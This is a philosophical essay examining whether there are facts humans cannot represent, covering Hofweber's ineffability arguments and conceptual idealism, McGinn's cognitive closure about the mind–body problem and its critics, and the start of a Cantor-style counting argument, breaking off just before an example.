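To present something, in this technical sense, a sentence must represent it truly and perspicuously. A sentence is perspicuous when its logical form corresponds in the right way to what it represents. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are plausibly true because of the same facts, but the second suggests that numbers are objects. Suppose the fact that Socrates is wise has just two constituents, Socrates and being wise. Then "Socrates is wise" matches the fact better than "Socrates instantiates wisdom", which seems to mention a third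 constituent, instantiation. When Eklund says in English that the aliens' terms refer to something other than objects, he describes alien structure, but the form of his sentence does not match that structure.

Suppose some angels speak an alien language that includes the word "flurg". Richardson proposes that we introduce a new word, "F", to refer to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. People often introduce words this way. We could call whoever robbed the grocery store yesterday "Pete the Robber" and start talking about him before we knew who he was. If "flurg" refers to something, then it seems that "F", a word of our language, now refers to it too.

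Eklund anticipated this strategy and answers that we still would not represent the thing as the angels do. We can use "F" to make true statements about it, but nothing in the form of "F" corresponds to its structure. For a similar reason, Hofweber did not allow "Omega" as a way of expressing an ineffable fact.

### Copying the structure as well

Richardson replies that we can borrow the structure along with the reference. Suppose that the crossbar of the letter A stands for Socrates, the upside-down V stands for being wise, and joining them says that Socrates is wise. The letter then has as much structure as the English sentence, even though it looks like a much less clear way of saying the same thing.

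In mathematical terms, there is a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, from the parts of the letter to the parts of the sentence. This is a function *h* that gives the same result whether we combine two parts and then apply *h*, or apply *h* to each part and then combine the results:

*h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*)

Here *a* is the crossbar, *b* is the upside-down V, and ∗ means drawing them together. *h*(*a*) is "Socrates", *h*(*b*) is "is wise", and ∘ means writing one after the other. The letter A therefore corresponds to the sentence "Socrates is wise".

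If the angels write their word as a dot inside a circle, we could write "CO" instead, with C corresponding to the dot and O to the circle. Almost any mark with two parts would do. Richardson agrees, and concludes that marks on their own do not display reality more or less well. Eklund can accept this too, because the structure that matters to him is in what the words mean.

Richardson therefore turns to logical form. He argues that we could stipulate that "Socrates instantiates wisdom" has the same logical form as "Socrates is wise", which would make it just as perspicuous. In the same way, we could stipulate that "F" has the logical form of the angels' word. That might amount to importing a piece of their language into ours, so he stipulates only that "F" has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the angels' word perspicuous. He admits that he cannot construct the map, because he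 would have to state the alien structure in his own terms. But he thinks this is a practical difficulty, and sees no reason why the stipulation could not work.

The weaker stipulation probably doesn't avoid the problem. English lacked whatever makes the angels' word perspicuous. If "F" now has it, English seems to have acquired a piece of an alien language, and Eklund never denied that humans might learn one. Otherwise, we are still only describing. Calling a word structured also doesn't give it a structure. People who had never asked a question could declare that "blip" has the form of a question, but this would change nothing unless they began using it to ask things. Eklund makes a similar comparison with someone who has no notion of a question and merely repeats other people's questions.

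### What the angels can do

The people who say "blip" and the people who say "F" clearly lack something, whatever the logical form of "blip". Richardson argues that they lack a kind of understanding. On some theories, people understand an utterance if they know, believe or perceive that it means a certain thing, which he calls indirect understanding. On others, they understand it if they believe or entertain its content when they hear it, which he calls direct understanding. He suggests that these theories don't compete, because they describe two different kinds of understanding.

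He thinks that human beings could understand the angels' language indirectly, because they could know roughly what "flurg" is supposed to refer to. This is a low standard for understanding, since someone who knows only that "flurg" means whatever the angels mean by it knows very little. But human beings probably could not understand the language directly. When an angel hears "flurg", it thinks about a flurg, whereas a person who hears the word can think only about whatever the angels are talking about.

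Richardson therefore defines an alien language by the mental abilities needed to understand it. A language is alien if directly understanding all of it requires abilities that people do not use to understand familiar languages directly, or requires using familiar abilities in fundamentally different ways. Similarly, a feature of the world is alien if a creature could represent it in thought only with abilities that familiar languages do not require.

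A language can be alien in this sense even if people can learn it. Suppose people could understand a language directly only by forming mental images. Many people can form such images, but if they don't need them to understand English, the language would be alien even though they could learn it. The definition assumes that a language determines which mental abilities a creature needs to understand it, which Richardson accepts is controversial. One person may picture a triangle on hearing the word "triangle" while another does not, yet both seem to understand the same word.

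Richardson also allows that humans may be unable to represent some features of the world in thought at all. A new word would not help, because although a word can get its reference from other people's use of it or from its causal connections to things, it is unclear whether a thought can get its content that way. Hofweber (2021), in *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, would deny that there are facts that humans cannot represent, on the grounds that talk of facts does not refer to independent things.

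Eklund considers a similar approach, which he calls "cognition-first", but is not sure how attractive it is. Suppose a language has sentences that consist of two names, "ab". On this approach, the language is only superficially alien if its speakers think of *a* and *b* as standing in some relation, but really alien if their thoughts contain no such relation. The approach has the advantage of suggesting where to look for differences that the words may not reveal. Mahant points out that aliens could make the same sounds as English speakers and mean something structurally different (a possibility that some philosophers have also raised about AI systems). He suggests that we might have to study the aliens' conventions and cognitive capacities to find out.

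This makes it harder to test a limit by changing the framework and seeing whether the limit moves. The easiest way to change a language is to add a word. If Richardson is right, adding "F" to English would remove a limit on what the language can represent, but its speakers would be no more able to think about flurgs than before. Someone who looked only at the language would wrongly conclude that the limit was gone. It would still be in the speakers' minds, and they could move it only by acquiring the mental abilities that the angels use.

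## The honeybee argument for facts that humans cannot represent

A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but it could never represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. More time and memory would not help, because a bee lacks the right kind of mind. Hofweber uses this example to argue that humans are probably limited in the same way. We can imagine aliens or gods as far above us as we are above the bee. They could list facts that we cannot represent, just as we can list facts that the bee cannot.

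The argument works even if no aliens exist who can represent facts that humans cannot. Jupiter had moons when there were bees but no people, and the bees could not represent that fact even though nobody was around to point it out. Likewise, there may be facts that humans cannot represent and that no creature has ever represented.

The argument resembles Nagel's story about people with a permanent mental age of nine, except that bees are real. But a bee may not have thoughts. Its internal states may only carry information about flowers, as tree rings do about a tree's age, without having contents that are true or false. Hofweber thinks this makes little difference, since the aliens could still point to contents that we can't think. That seems too quick, because if bees have no concepts, their case shows that a creature without concepts cannot represent facts in the relevant sense, but gives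 little reason to expect that creatures with concepts will miss any. The nine-year-olds are a better comparison here because they have concepts.

Hofweber also argues from evolution. Human minds developed to cope with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, including things our ancestors needed to eat or avoid. Parts of reality, such as the very small, are quite unlike these objects, so we should expect that some facts do not fit into minds like ours. However, physicists describe the very small in great detail using mathematics that no early human needed, so an ability can extend far beyond what it evolved for. This weakens the argument but does not show that human thought has no limit.

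The claim that human beings can in principle represent every fact is what Hofweber calls the effability thesis. If it is true, then the facts that obtain and the facts that people can represent are exactly the same. These look like two very different things, so we should want to know why they coincide. The world's influence on our minds might explain why we are often right, but not why nothing escapes us. Perhaps the world happens to be simple enough for us, or our ancestors were still climbing towards a complete set of concepts and we have just reached the top. Either would be remarkable luck. If our minds had made the world, the match would be no surprise, but there would have been electrons without us. Hofweber concludes that, unless someone can explain the match, we should expect the effability thesis to be false. (He also gives a counting argument, which starts from there being more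 real numbers than sentences.)

### Objects, properties and structure

"Socrates is wise" ascribes a property to an object. People may be unable to state a fact because they cannot refer to an object, cannot ascribe a property, or lack a kind of sentence that the fact requires.

When Hofweber asks whether a fact is ineffable, he assumes that we can refer to every object, because the incommunicability test lets us borrow a name for any of them. This includes objects that never affect anything, which people might be unable to pick out by themselves. He accepts that someone could define ineffability more strictly, but the stricter notion would tell us little about whether human minds are good enough to understand reality.

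An alien could also give us a predicate, such as Hofweber's example "is wallereanesfsa". We could then say truly that some rock is wallereanesfsa, which might count as representing the fact even if we did not understand what we had said. But if every property is free, the question of whether there are facts we cannot represent becomes trivial. Whenever something is the case, every object has the property of being such that it is the case. An alien could name that property for any fact, and we could then say something that is true exactly when the fact obtains by ascribing the property to a teaspoon. Hofweber does not decide whether properties should be free in general, but he would exclude ones like this.

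The serious case is structure, and Hofweber again uses the word "because" as his example. Neither "The cellar flooded because the pipe burst" nor its denial seems to ascribe a property to an object. Since one of them is true, at least one truth does not have subject–predicate form, and others may need forms that no human language has.

If our minds could not put a thought together in the required way, an alien could not help us by teaching us a new word. Hofweber calls facts that require such thoughts structurally ineffable, and thinks that they are what his arguments really support. Some unfamiliar structures may be learnable, as in Eklund's story about the explorer, but structurally ineffable facts would require structures that human minds could never acquire.

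### Filcheva's objection

In *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, a doctoral dissertation that Hofweber co-directed, Filcheva (2017) argues that the idea of structurally ineffable facts is incoherent. She asks what such truths would be about.

Suppose the truths that humans cannot represent are about familiar kinds of things, such as objects and events, but combine them in an unfamiliar way. Some aliens write one of these truths as "E\*\*\*\*B", where "E" names a physical object and the asterisks stand for the structure that we cannot grasp. We can at least infer that there is some physical object, just as we can infer "Something is wise" from "Socrates is wise". Filcheva argues that we understand this kind of inference only because we know which forms of sentence it applies to, namely those that ascribe a property to a thing or relate things to one another. If we can draw the inference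 from the aliens' sentence, that sentence must have one of those forms, so its structure is not ineffable.

Now suppose that the truths are about something, X, that fits none of our categories. If we could ascribe any property to X in a subject–predicate sentence, X would belong to a familiar category and the previous argument would apply. If we could not, X would not be a thing even in the thinnest sense, in which numbers, events and anything else we can say something about are things. Filcheva concludes that the proposal is self-defeating, since it requires X to be a thing.

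Someone might reply that the aliens' sentence has a familiar part inside a larger structure that we cannot grasp. Filcheva answers that the larger structure would have to relate the familiar part to something else, and we know what it is to relate things. We might be unable to grasp the particular relation, but then we would lack a piece of content, not a structure. She admits that this answer may prove too much. It would also turn "because" into the name of an ordinary relation between two states of affairs, which many philosophers would dispute.

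If she is right about "because", Hofweber chose a bad example of structure. But a creature that could not grasp the relation the word expresses would still be unable to say why the cellar flooded, so it would have the same limit even if we no longer called that limit structural.

Filcheva also assumes that every truth is about something. "It is raining" can be true, though "it" does not seem to refer to anything. Her later article, *Can there be a feature‐placing language?* (2023), argues that no language could consist entirely of such sentences, because they would lack the internal structure that meaning requires. That may be so, but a single truth that is not about any thing would be enough to cast doubt on her assumption. (She could reply that "It is raining" is about a place.)

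The inhabitants of Eklund's planet, who do not believe in objects, would presumably refuse to say that their truths are about some thing. People defending these truths in English can hardly avoid saying it. The argument may therefore show that we cannot explain in our own terms what structurally ineffable truths would be about. Someone who believes in such truths could accept that conclusion.

In a later chapter, Filcheva argues against ineffable truths of every kind, on the grounds that a single reality must allow a single unified description. She still suggests that people might gain an ineffable insight into why anything exists at all, but it would not be a truth that they could think or state. Moore held a similar view about ineffable knowledge.

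### Why nobody would run into them

If there are ineffable facts, it is puzzling that people never seem to encounter any. We might expect someone to open a door and find that they could not describe or even think about what they saw, or scientists to regularly reach questions whose answers they recognised as beyond human concepts. According to Hofweber, neither seems to happen, although McGinn would say that the mind–body problem is one such question.

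Hofweber's explanation is that we may be like the people who could add, subtract and multiply but not divide. The whole numbers are closed under those three operations, meaning that adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number. They therefore form a sub-algebra of the fractions, a smaller system inside a larger one.

The arithmeticians could get beyond the whole numbers if someone gave them just one fraction, ½. They could multiply it by itself to get ¼ and then ⅛, and by adding and multiplying they could reach ¾ or 5⅛. They still could not reach ⅓, because adding, subtracting and multiplying such fractions always gives denominators that are powers of two. If they could also divide, they could reach every fraction.

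According to the sub-algebra hypothesis, the facts that people can represent are like the whole numbers, and relations such as causing and explaining are like operations on them. If we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. Someone who kept asking "why?" would then never arrive at an ineffable fact, even if there were many. A few questions, such as "What are all the ineffable facts?", would be exceptions. Hofweber adds that such a system would be stable, because creatures with one would have little need to develop it further.

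*Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, an Oxford University Press blog post for general readers, drew the objection that anyone who can multiply can work out division. The arithmeticians might ask which number gives 1 when doubled. Hofweber's version prevents this by limiting their language to names for the whole numbers, signs for the three operations, an equals sign, and words such as "and" and "not". It has no variables and no words such as "some" or "every", so they can deny that 2 × 0 = 1 and that 2 × 1 = 1, but they cannot ask whether any number gives 1 when doubled.

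This answers the objection, but people with so little language could not state the mistaken belief that every number is whole. If we add "some" and "every" so that they can state it, they can also ask about doubling. They might answer that no such number exists, but the question could make them curious. Human languages have these words, and mathematicians have often introduced new numbers because an equation had no solution among the old ones. Humans should therefore be harder to trap than the arithmeticians.

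The animals Hofweber starts from do not fit the hypothesis well either. In the Oxford University Press post, a squirrel lives on a window sill of the unemployment office in Athens. Suppose the government closes the office to save money, and the clerk who used to leave crumbs on the sill stops coming. The squirrel goes hungry because of the economic crisis, so something it can represent has a cause it cannot represent. If we are like the squirrel, some ordinary events should have causes we cannot represent. Hofweber could reply that squirrels do not ask about causes, and that creatures who do will develop new concepts until their system is closed. This is plausible, but it means the squirrel is a poor guide to our situation.

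The effability thesis would also explain why nobody encounters ineffable facts, since there would be none. Hofweber acknowledges this, but he prefers the sub-algebra hypothesis because he thinks there are independent reasons to believe in ineffable facts. The hypothesis therefore can't be better supported than those reasons are.

### Modesty about reality as a whole

If the hypothesis is right, ineffable facts make no difference to most inquiry. Hofweber's examples in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* are why a car won't start and what caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. We can represent the answers to such questions, so we have no special reason to be humble about them.

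Questions about reality as a whole are different. We can ask whether everything is material, and we can state both possible answers. But if everything we can think about is material, "yes" will seem obviously right, just as it would seem obvious to the arithmeticians that every number is whole. We might be wrong for the same reason they are. Hofweber recommends modesty about such questions, meaning that we should keep asking them but be less confident in our answers than we are elsewhere.

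Hofweber distinguishes this from an idle doubt. If you can see that everyone in a room is sitting down, it would be silly to hesitate because an invisible person might be standing in the corner, since you have no reason to believe in invisible people. But Hofweber thinks we do have reasons to believe in ineffable facts. How modest we should be depends on how strong those reasons are, which he leaves open. Judging by the squirrel example, it may also be a mistake to exempt ordinary questions from this modesty altogether.

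### Needing an assistant

After arguing for ineffable facts, Hofweber says that the arguments depend on the assumption that facts exist independently of us. He believes this is false because of how people talk about facts and propositions. A proposition, if there are such things, is what someone says or believes, and it may be true or false.

In "Anna said that it rained", the name "Anna" refers to a person. On the more common view, "that it rained" also refers to something, a proposition. On the other view, the clause specifies what Anna said without referring to anything. Hofweber's *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism* offers some evidence for the second view. Fearing that your mother will reject you is different from fearing the proposition that your mother will reject you, which only someone with a phobia of propositions would do. If the clause referred to the proposition,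 we might expect the two fears to be the same.

But if Anna said that it rained, it follows that she said something, so it looks as though there must be some thing that she said. Hofweber's answer begins with an inference that has nothing to do with propositions:

1. I need an assistant.
2. So I need something.

This inference is good even if I need no particular person, because any competent assistant would do. Hofweber also says that his daughter wants a unicorn, so she wants something, although there are no unicorns. If "something" always meant that the world contains a thing of the relevant kind, the premise about his daughter could be true and the conclusion false. So "something" must have another use, in which it takes the place of an expression such as "an assistant", "a unicorn" or "that it rained", whether or not that expression refers to anything.

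Hofweber proposes that on this use, "I need something" is equivalent to an infinitely long sentence: I need an assistant, or I need a unicorn, or I need a holiday, and so on, with one part for every way of completing "I need …" in the speaker's language. Each part implies the whole, as the inference requires. Any other meaning that followed from every part would also follow from the long sentence, so it could not be stronger than the long sentence. Hofweber thinks the long sentence is the simplest meaning that makes the inference valid.

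"Everything" also has two uses. "Everything exists" seems true when it is about all the things there are. But if it is equivalent to a long series of sentences joined by "and", it is false, because it implies that Santa and the Easter Bunny exist.

Hofweber uses "internalism" for the view that "that"-clauses do not refer and that "something" and "everything" have this second use when people talk about propositions. The opposing view, externalism, is that the clauses do refer, and that "everything" covers all the propositions there are. If internalism is right, "We can represent every proposition" is equivalent to:

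We can represent that grass is green, and we can represent that snow is black, and …

This continues through every sentence of our language, true or false. We can represent what any sentence of our language expresses by using that sentence, so each part is true, and therefore the effability thesis is true.

This version ignores words such as "it". If John points at a flamingo and says that it is pink, then he said something, even if no sentence of our language picks out that particular flamingo without the help of pointing. Hofweber therefore leaves gaps in the sentences, which any objects can fill. "John said something" becomes:

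∃*x* ⋁ (John said that *p*[*x*])

Here ∃*x* means "there are objects *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on", and ⋁ joins a long list of alternatives with "or". One alternative is that John said that *x*₁ is pink, and another is that he said that *x*₁ is taller than *x*₂. The effability thesis becomes:

∀*x* ⋀ (that *p*[*x*] is effable)

This means that for every sentence on the list, we can represent the result whatever objects fill the gaps. That is true only if we can refer to every object. Hofweber assumes that we can because being unable to refer to some objects would not show that our minds are inadequate, but his conclusion also depends on this assumption.

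If internalism is right, the arguments for ineffable facts fail. There is no independent range of facts for our minds to match, so there is no lucky match to explain. Evolution may have fixed how we think, but it does not follow that any facts are out of our reach. We can still state facts that a honeybee cannot represent, such as the fact that there is a crisis in Greece. But on this view no creature could stand in that relation to us, because we can already represent every fact. Even aliens with much better spaceships than ours could not represent more.

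### The charge of trickery

The argument is about everything that is the case, yet it relies on the meaning of the word "something", so it is easy to suspect a trick. Hofweber says that he feels this worry "just as much as the next person".

Hofweber compares himself with a man who claims to own everything because, he says, "everything" covers only his own belongings. The man is wrong about the word, and he leaves out other people's belongings. Hofweber denies that internalism leaves anything out in this way. If propositions are not things, there is no larger collection from which we have selected our own.

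Perhaps we could ask about sentences instead, since they are things that people can write on paper. Could an alien write a true sentence that we could never translate? Hofweber answers that a sentence is true only if it has a true content. If internalism is right, we can express any content the sentence has, and if it has none, it is a meaningless scribble. Hofweber also imagines someone who gives up on truth and content but insists that the aliens have something better, truth\* and content\*. He replies that the aliens may well have these, but that this doesn't make them better than us at representing facts.

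These replies are consistent, but other speakers could use them too. Suppose the arithmeticians had the word "everything" and used it as Hofweber says we do. Their sentence "We can represent every fact" would then cover only what their own sentences can express, so it would be true in their language. We could still point out that they cannot represent the fact that half of 1 is less than 1, and they could not have learned this from their argument. Hofweber can say that we differ from them because nobody could find a similar gap in our language, but that claim relies on internalism.

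### The facts and the things

Hofweber accepts that his conclusion is a form of idealism, the view that minds have a central place in reality. He calls his version conceptual idealism, the view that the range of possible facts depends on us, although which of them obtain generally does not. He rejects ontological idealism, the view that what exists depends on minds, because there were dinosaurs long before there were people.

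For this to be possible, facts must not be among the things that exist, or they would be as independent of us as dinosaurs are. Internalism implies that they are not, because if "the fact that snow is white" is not the kind of expression that refers, then nothing that exists is the fact that snow is white. Hofweber compares such expressions to the word "nothing". Once we understand that "nothing" does not refer to anything, we know, without searching the world, that there is no object called the Nothing. It is still a fact that snow is white, but when we say so we are describing snow, not mentioning a further thing.

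"Depends" is a strong word for the relationship between the range of facts and human minds. Hofweber says that if human beings had had simpler minds, they might have been able to represent fewer facts, but just as many facts would have existed. Nor could any change in our minds enable us to represent more facts than we already can in principle. So the range of facts would not shrink or grow with our abilities, although we would normally expect it to if it depended on them. On his view, the way we talk about facts still guarantees that their range matches what we can represent in principle. A reader could accept this guarantee and still feel that it gives human minds a smaller place in reality than the word "idealism" suggests.

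Hofweber's 2023 book defends conceptual idealism at length. Eklund praises the book's originality and notes that much of it is about whether the overall strategy is legitimate. That focus is sensible, since many readers will doubt that facts about language could support so large a conclusion.

They might also doubt the linguistic claim. Even if "that"-clauses do not refer, it does not follow that "something" is limited to what our own sentences can express. Suppose Eklund's explorer says, "They told me something that no English sentence could express." On Hofweber's account this must be false, because in English they told her something only if they told her that *p*, for some English sentence *p* with its gaps filled. Yet it sounds like an ordinary remark that might be true. With a less demanding meaning of "something", the remark could be true and we could still infer "I need something"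 from "I need an assistant". Hofweber prefers his account because it is simpler, but simplicity seems a weak reason to rule out facts that humans cannot represent.

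## McGinn's claim that the mind–body problem is closed to us

Under Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis, people who keep asking "why?" never reach a fact they cannot represent. McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that they have already reached one. Nobody can explain how millions of nerve cells, none of them conscious, produce a pain or an experience of yellow, when kidney cells do not. McGinn believes that an explanation exists but that humans will never be able to grasp it.

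He calls this predicament cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. A mind may also be able to ask a question whose answer it cannot grasp. McGinn imagines a "Humean mind", named after David Hume, which can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with the temperature, and wonder whether this had to happen. It could never find out, because the answer involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and therefore cannot think about.

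### The argument in steps

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. We could form a concept of P only through introspection, through perceiving the brain, or by inference from what we perceive.
3. Introspection reveals our conscious states, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Perception reveals the brain's spatial properties, and no property of that kind could explain consciousness.
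5. Inference from what we perceive introduces only more properties of the same general kind.
6. So we cannot form a concept of P.

To support step 1, McGinn compares consciousness with life. Life came from inorganic matter, and we assume this happened in some natural way even if we never learn how. Someone who thinks the link between brain and consciousness is a basic law, with no further explanation, will reject the argument at this step.

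McGinn adds a second reason for pessimism about introspection. People cannot conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. A general theory of consciousness would explain the bat's experiences too, and he thinks nobody could understand that part of the theory without knowing what those experiences are like. This rules out a complete theory at most, so people might still solve the problem for human brains.

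Step 4 relies on the idea that the senses present everything as laid out in space. We can understand how molecules make up a liquid because both are spatial, and the liquid consists of the molecules. A pain does not seem to consist of smaller things arranged in space. McGinn invites readers to think of anything they might perceive in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.

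Scientists often think about things they cannot perceive, so McGinn's argument depends heavily on step 5. According to McGinn, we get the concept of a molecule by thinking of visible objects and imagining much smaller ones. More generally, we need to introduce only what will explain our data. If the data are physical events in the brain, we never need to mention consciousness to explain them, so we never need the property that explains consciousness either.

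But scientists can also ask people what they feel while recording their brain activity, so consciousness is part of the correlations they want to explain. McGinn relies on these correlations in step 1. In the later steps he considers introspection and the brain separately, and concludes that studying the brain "alone" will not lead to P. That may be true, but explaining the correlations might require a concept that neither source would supply by itself.

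Step 2 is doubtful too, since McGinn says that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection. Physicists use such concepts to describe matter. For example, they use complex numbers to represent quantum states, which are not small versions of anything visible. McGinn could say that people's concepts of the brain and of pain will always begin with perception and introspection, but it would not follow that those concepts must stay limited to what perception and introspection provide.

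### A mystery that comes from us

If McGinn's argument works, the limit is in our faculties. He writes that the sense of miracle "comes from us and not from the world". The theory that explains consciousness would be no more remarkable than an account of how the liver makes bile, and it might be simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and many animals have it. Language came late, yet we understand it better.

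McGinn treats the puzzle of how physical beings could know anything about abstract numbers differently from the mind–body problem. He thinks this mystery comes from the nature of numbers, and that we might reasonably respond by doubting that numbers exist.

McGinn is less sure whether the problem of consciousness is closed only to minds like ours. Larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts of the brain by perceiving it. A mind that thought about brains and experiences as we think about numbers might solve the problem easily, but McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible. This question matters more than he allows, because if no possible mind could have the concept needed to solve the problem, it is odd to call the limit a peculiarity of our minds.

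### Fodor and Chomsky

McGinn drew on two thinkers who had argued for limits without starting from consciousness. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation prevents it from having certain significant beliefs. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) traces this view to Fodor's argument that anything that can think must have some built-in structure, since things without any, such as bricks, have no beliefs. Fodor could not see how such a structure could fail to restrict what a mind can believe. He also held that all our basic concepts, even that of a proton, are innate, and that we can only combine them. If so, nothing guarantees that they include the concepts needed for a true science.

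The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human beings can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, points out that the genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. He expects our mental capacities to be limited in the same way, and calls this a "truism". Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. What counts as a mystery depends on the creature, so another intelligence might wonder why we find our mysteries difficult.

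Vlerick objects that both arguments confuse a way of representing something with the thing represented. Suppose one creature locates points by coordinates, while another divides space into frames and each frame into smaller frames. The second may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can still represent every point as precisely as the first. So a mind can be restricted in how it represents things and still be able to represent all of them.

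This shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. But sometimes a mind has no other way to represent something, as with the rats and prime numbers. Fodor and Chomsky have given a reason, though not a proof, to expect that human thought leaves something out. Neither of them can identify what it is, but McGinn claims that he can.

### Dennett's monkey

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that naming a specific mystery weakened the position. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of McGinn's essays, he observed that a monkey can't understand our questions about electrons, let alone the answers. It "isn't baffled, not even a little bit." We do understand the question about consciousness, so Dennett wanted an actual example of a creature that can understand a question but could never understand the answer.

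The Humean mind is imaginary, so it does not meet this demand. McGinn also mentions children, but they usually grow up and learn the answer. The best reply is that an answer may need concepts that the question does not. Hofweber's arithmeticians, given the word "some", could ask whether some number doubled gives 1, but could not name that number. So Dennett's monkey does not settle the matter. Dennett is still right that nobody has produced a real case. The animals that make closure seem plausible are not the kind of example McGinn needs.

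Dennett also asks why people couldn't understand the sentences that explain consciousness, since Chomsky and Fodor both say that people can understand infinitely many sentences. But the arithmeticians could understand infinitely many sentences without understanding any about a half.

Dennett's most practical complaint is that McGinn hardly looked at the relevant science. McGinn wrote that an explanation would need a level of description between conscious experience and the physical brain. Dennett answers that cognitive scientists already have one, the level at which we describe a computer's software. McGinn had considered computation, but found it as mysterious that computation could produce consciousness as that matter could. They disagree about whether the software level explains consciousness, and McGinn's claim that the mind–body problem is closed to us would not settle that disagreement.

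### Representing or understanding

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of using "understanding" in two senses. In one sense, people understand something if they have an accurate, connected account of it. In the other, they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them, even if it is false, like Ptolemy's astronomy. People might therefore have a true theory of consciousness and still be baffled by it. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn wants to show that we cannot have such a theory, but that his evidence is only about bafflement.

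In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many edges and faces it has, but probably none of them can picture one. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understood it.

McGinn's conclusion is about representing. He considers the suggestion that we might already have the explanation without finding it intelligible, because we know the brain through one faculty and consciousness through another. McGinn rejects this, since he doubts that we would still be shaking our heads if God offered us P "on a plate". In his view, what we lack is the concept. (We can of course use the letter "P" for whatever explains consciousness, but this is a label, like "Omega".)

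The accusation still weakens step 4, where McGinn rules out every perceptible property on the grounds that it would leave us baffled. If a correct explanation can be baffling, P might be something neuroscientists have already measured. His only basis for excluding this possibility is the thought about the plate, which he supports with little more than a rhetorical question.

McGinn could reply that physicists who cannot picture a quantum state can still calculate how often an experiment will have each result. Nobody knows how to work out similarly, from a description of a brain, that its owner must be in pain. So we lack an explanation, and are not just uncomfortable with one we have. This seems right, but it shows only that we do not have the explanation now. McGinn claims that there is a limit on what we can represent, and most of his evidence is that we do not understand how the mind and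 body are related.

### What tools can add

McGinn's critics also say he underestimates tools. Dennett doubts that an unaided brain could grasp even long division, which people manage with pencil and paper. McGinn once compared our cognitive weaknesses to our inability to fly, and Vlerick replies that we fly in aeroplanes.

Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reasoned from evolution, much as Hofweber does, that humans would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong. Human biology has changed little since then, but mathematics and instruments have extended what people can represent. Metaphors also help physicists understand quantum states intuitively, for example as waves, and experts gradually develop a feel for which results are plausible. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get slower and more expensive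 rather than stop abruptly.

McGinn can answer that we lack a kind of concept, which a tool that only makes us faster will not provide. But mathematics has given people new concepts as well as speed. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may never be fully represented, but they conclude that anyone who calls a problem closed must show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could show that, or show in advance that some combination will be enough.

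The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing that people can explain anything that can be explained. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. Brains and computers are already universal, meaning that, given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. If we lack something that no computer could supply, he thinks Rees is saying that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

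The second half of this argument assumes that whatever people cannot explain has no explanation. Fodor raises a similar worry about McGinn in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books). He writes that the only substantive notion of explanation we have is explanation for us, and asks how an explanation that only God can understand differs from no explanation at all. The example of the rats suggests an answer, since there is an explanation of where the food is in a prime-number maze, though no rat could grasp it.

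Deutsch would say that rats explain nothing, whereas people can keep finding better explanations without end. Chomsky replies that something infinite may still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek, and there are infinitely many integers, but they do not include all the real numbers. The first example is weak, because we can say in English most of what people say in Greek. The second is better, since no integer can replace the square root of two.

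Universal computation does not make the solution to the mind–body problem understandable to us either. Suppose that a Martian understands how brains produce consciousness, and that a computer could carry out everything that happens in the Martian's head. Given enough paper and time, a person could work through the same steps by hand without understanding the theory. Similarly, one commenter in the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discussion says that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for. The person could ask the simulated Martian to explain the theory, but if the real Martian could not have explained it to us, the simulation could not do so either.

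## Properties that no finite description picks out

English has infinitely many sentences, but Chomsky pointed out that an infinite set can still leave things out. A proof that the mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891 implies that an infinite collection of things has more properties than English has sentences to describe them.

Here, a property is any way of dividing things into those that have it and those that lack it. Two descriptions that divide things in the same way describe the same property.

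### The counting argument

With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 strings of one character, 729 of two and 19,683 of three. If we list shorter strings first, and strings of equal length in alphabetical order, every string has a definite place in the list. Most of the strings are gibberish, but crossing those out leaves a list of all the descriptions. The same method works if we add digits, mathematical symbols and the characters used in computer code.

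If a machine has infinitely many possible states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Cantor's method shows that no list contains every property of these states.

1. Suppose someone offers a list of properties, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and claims that it is complete.
2. Define a new property, D, as follows. State 1 has D if and only if it lacks P₁, state 2 has D if and only if it lacks P₂, and in general state *n* has D if and only if it lacks Pₙ.
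3. D is not P₁, because they disagree about state 1. It is not P₂, because they disagree about state 2. For every *n*, D and Pₙ disagree about state *n*.
4. So D is missing from the list.
5. These steps work for any list, so no list is complete.

For example, the list might begin like this:

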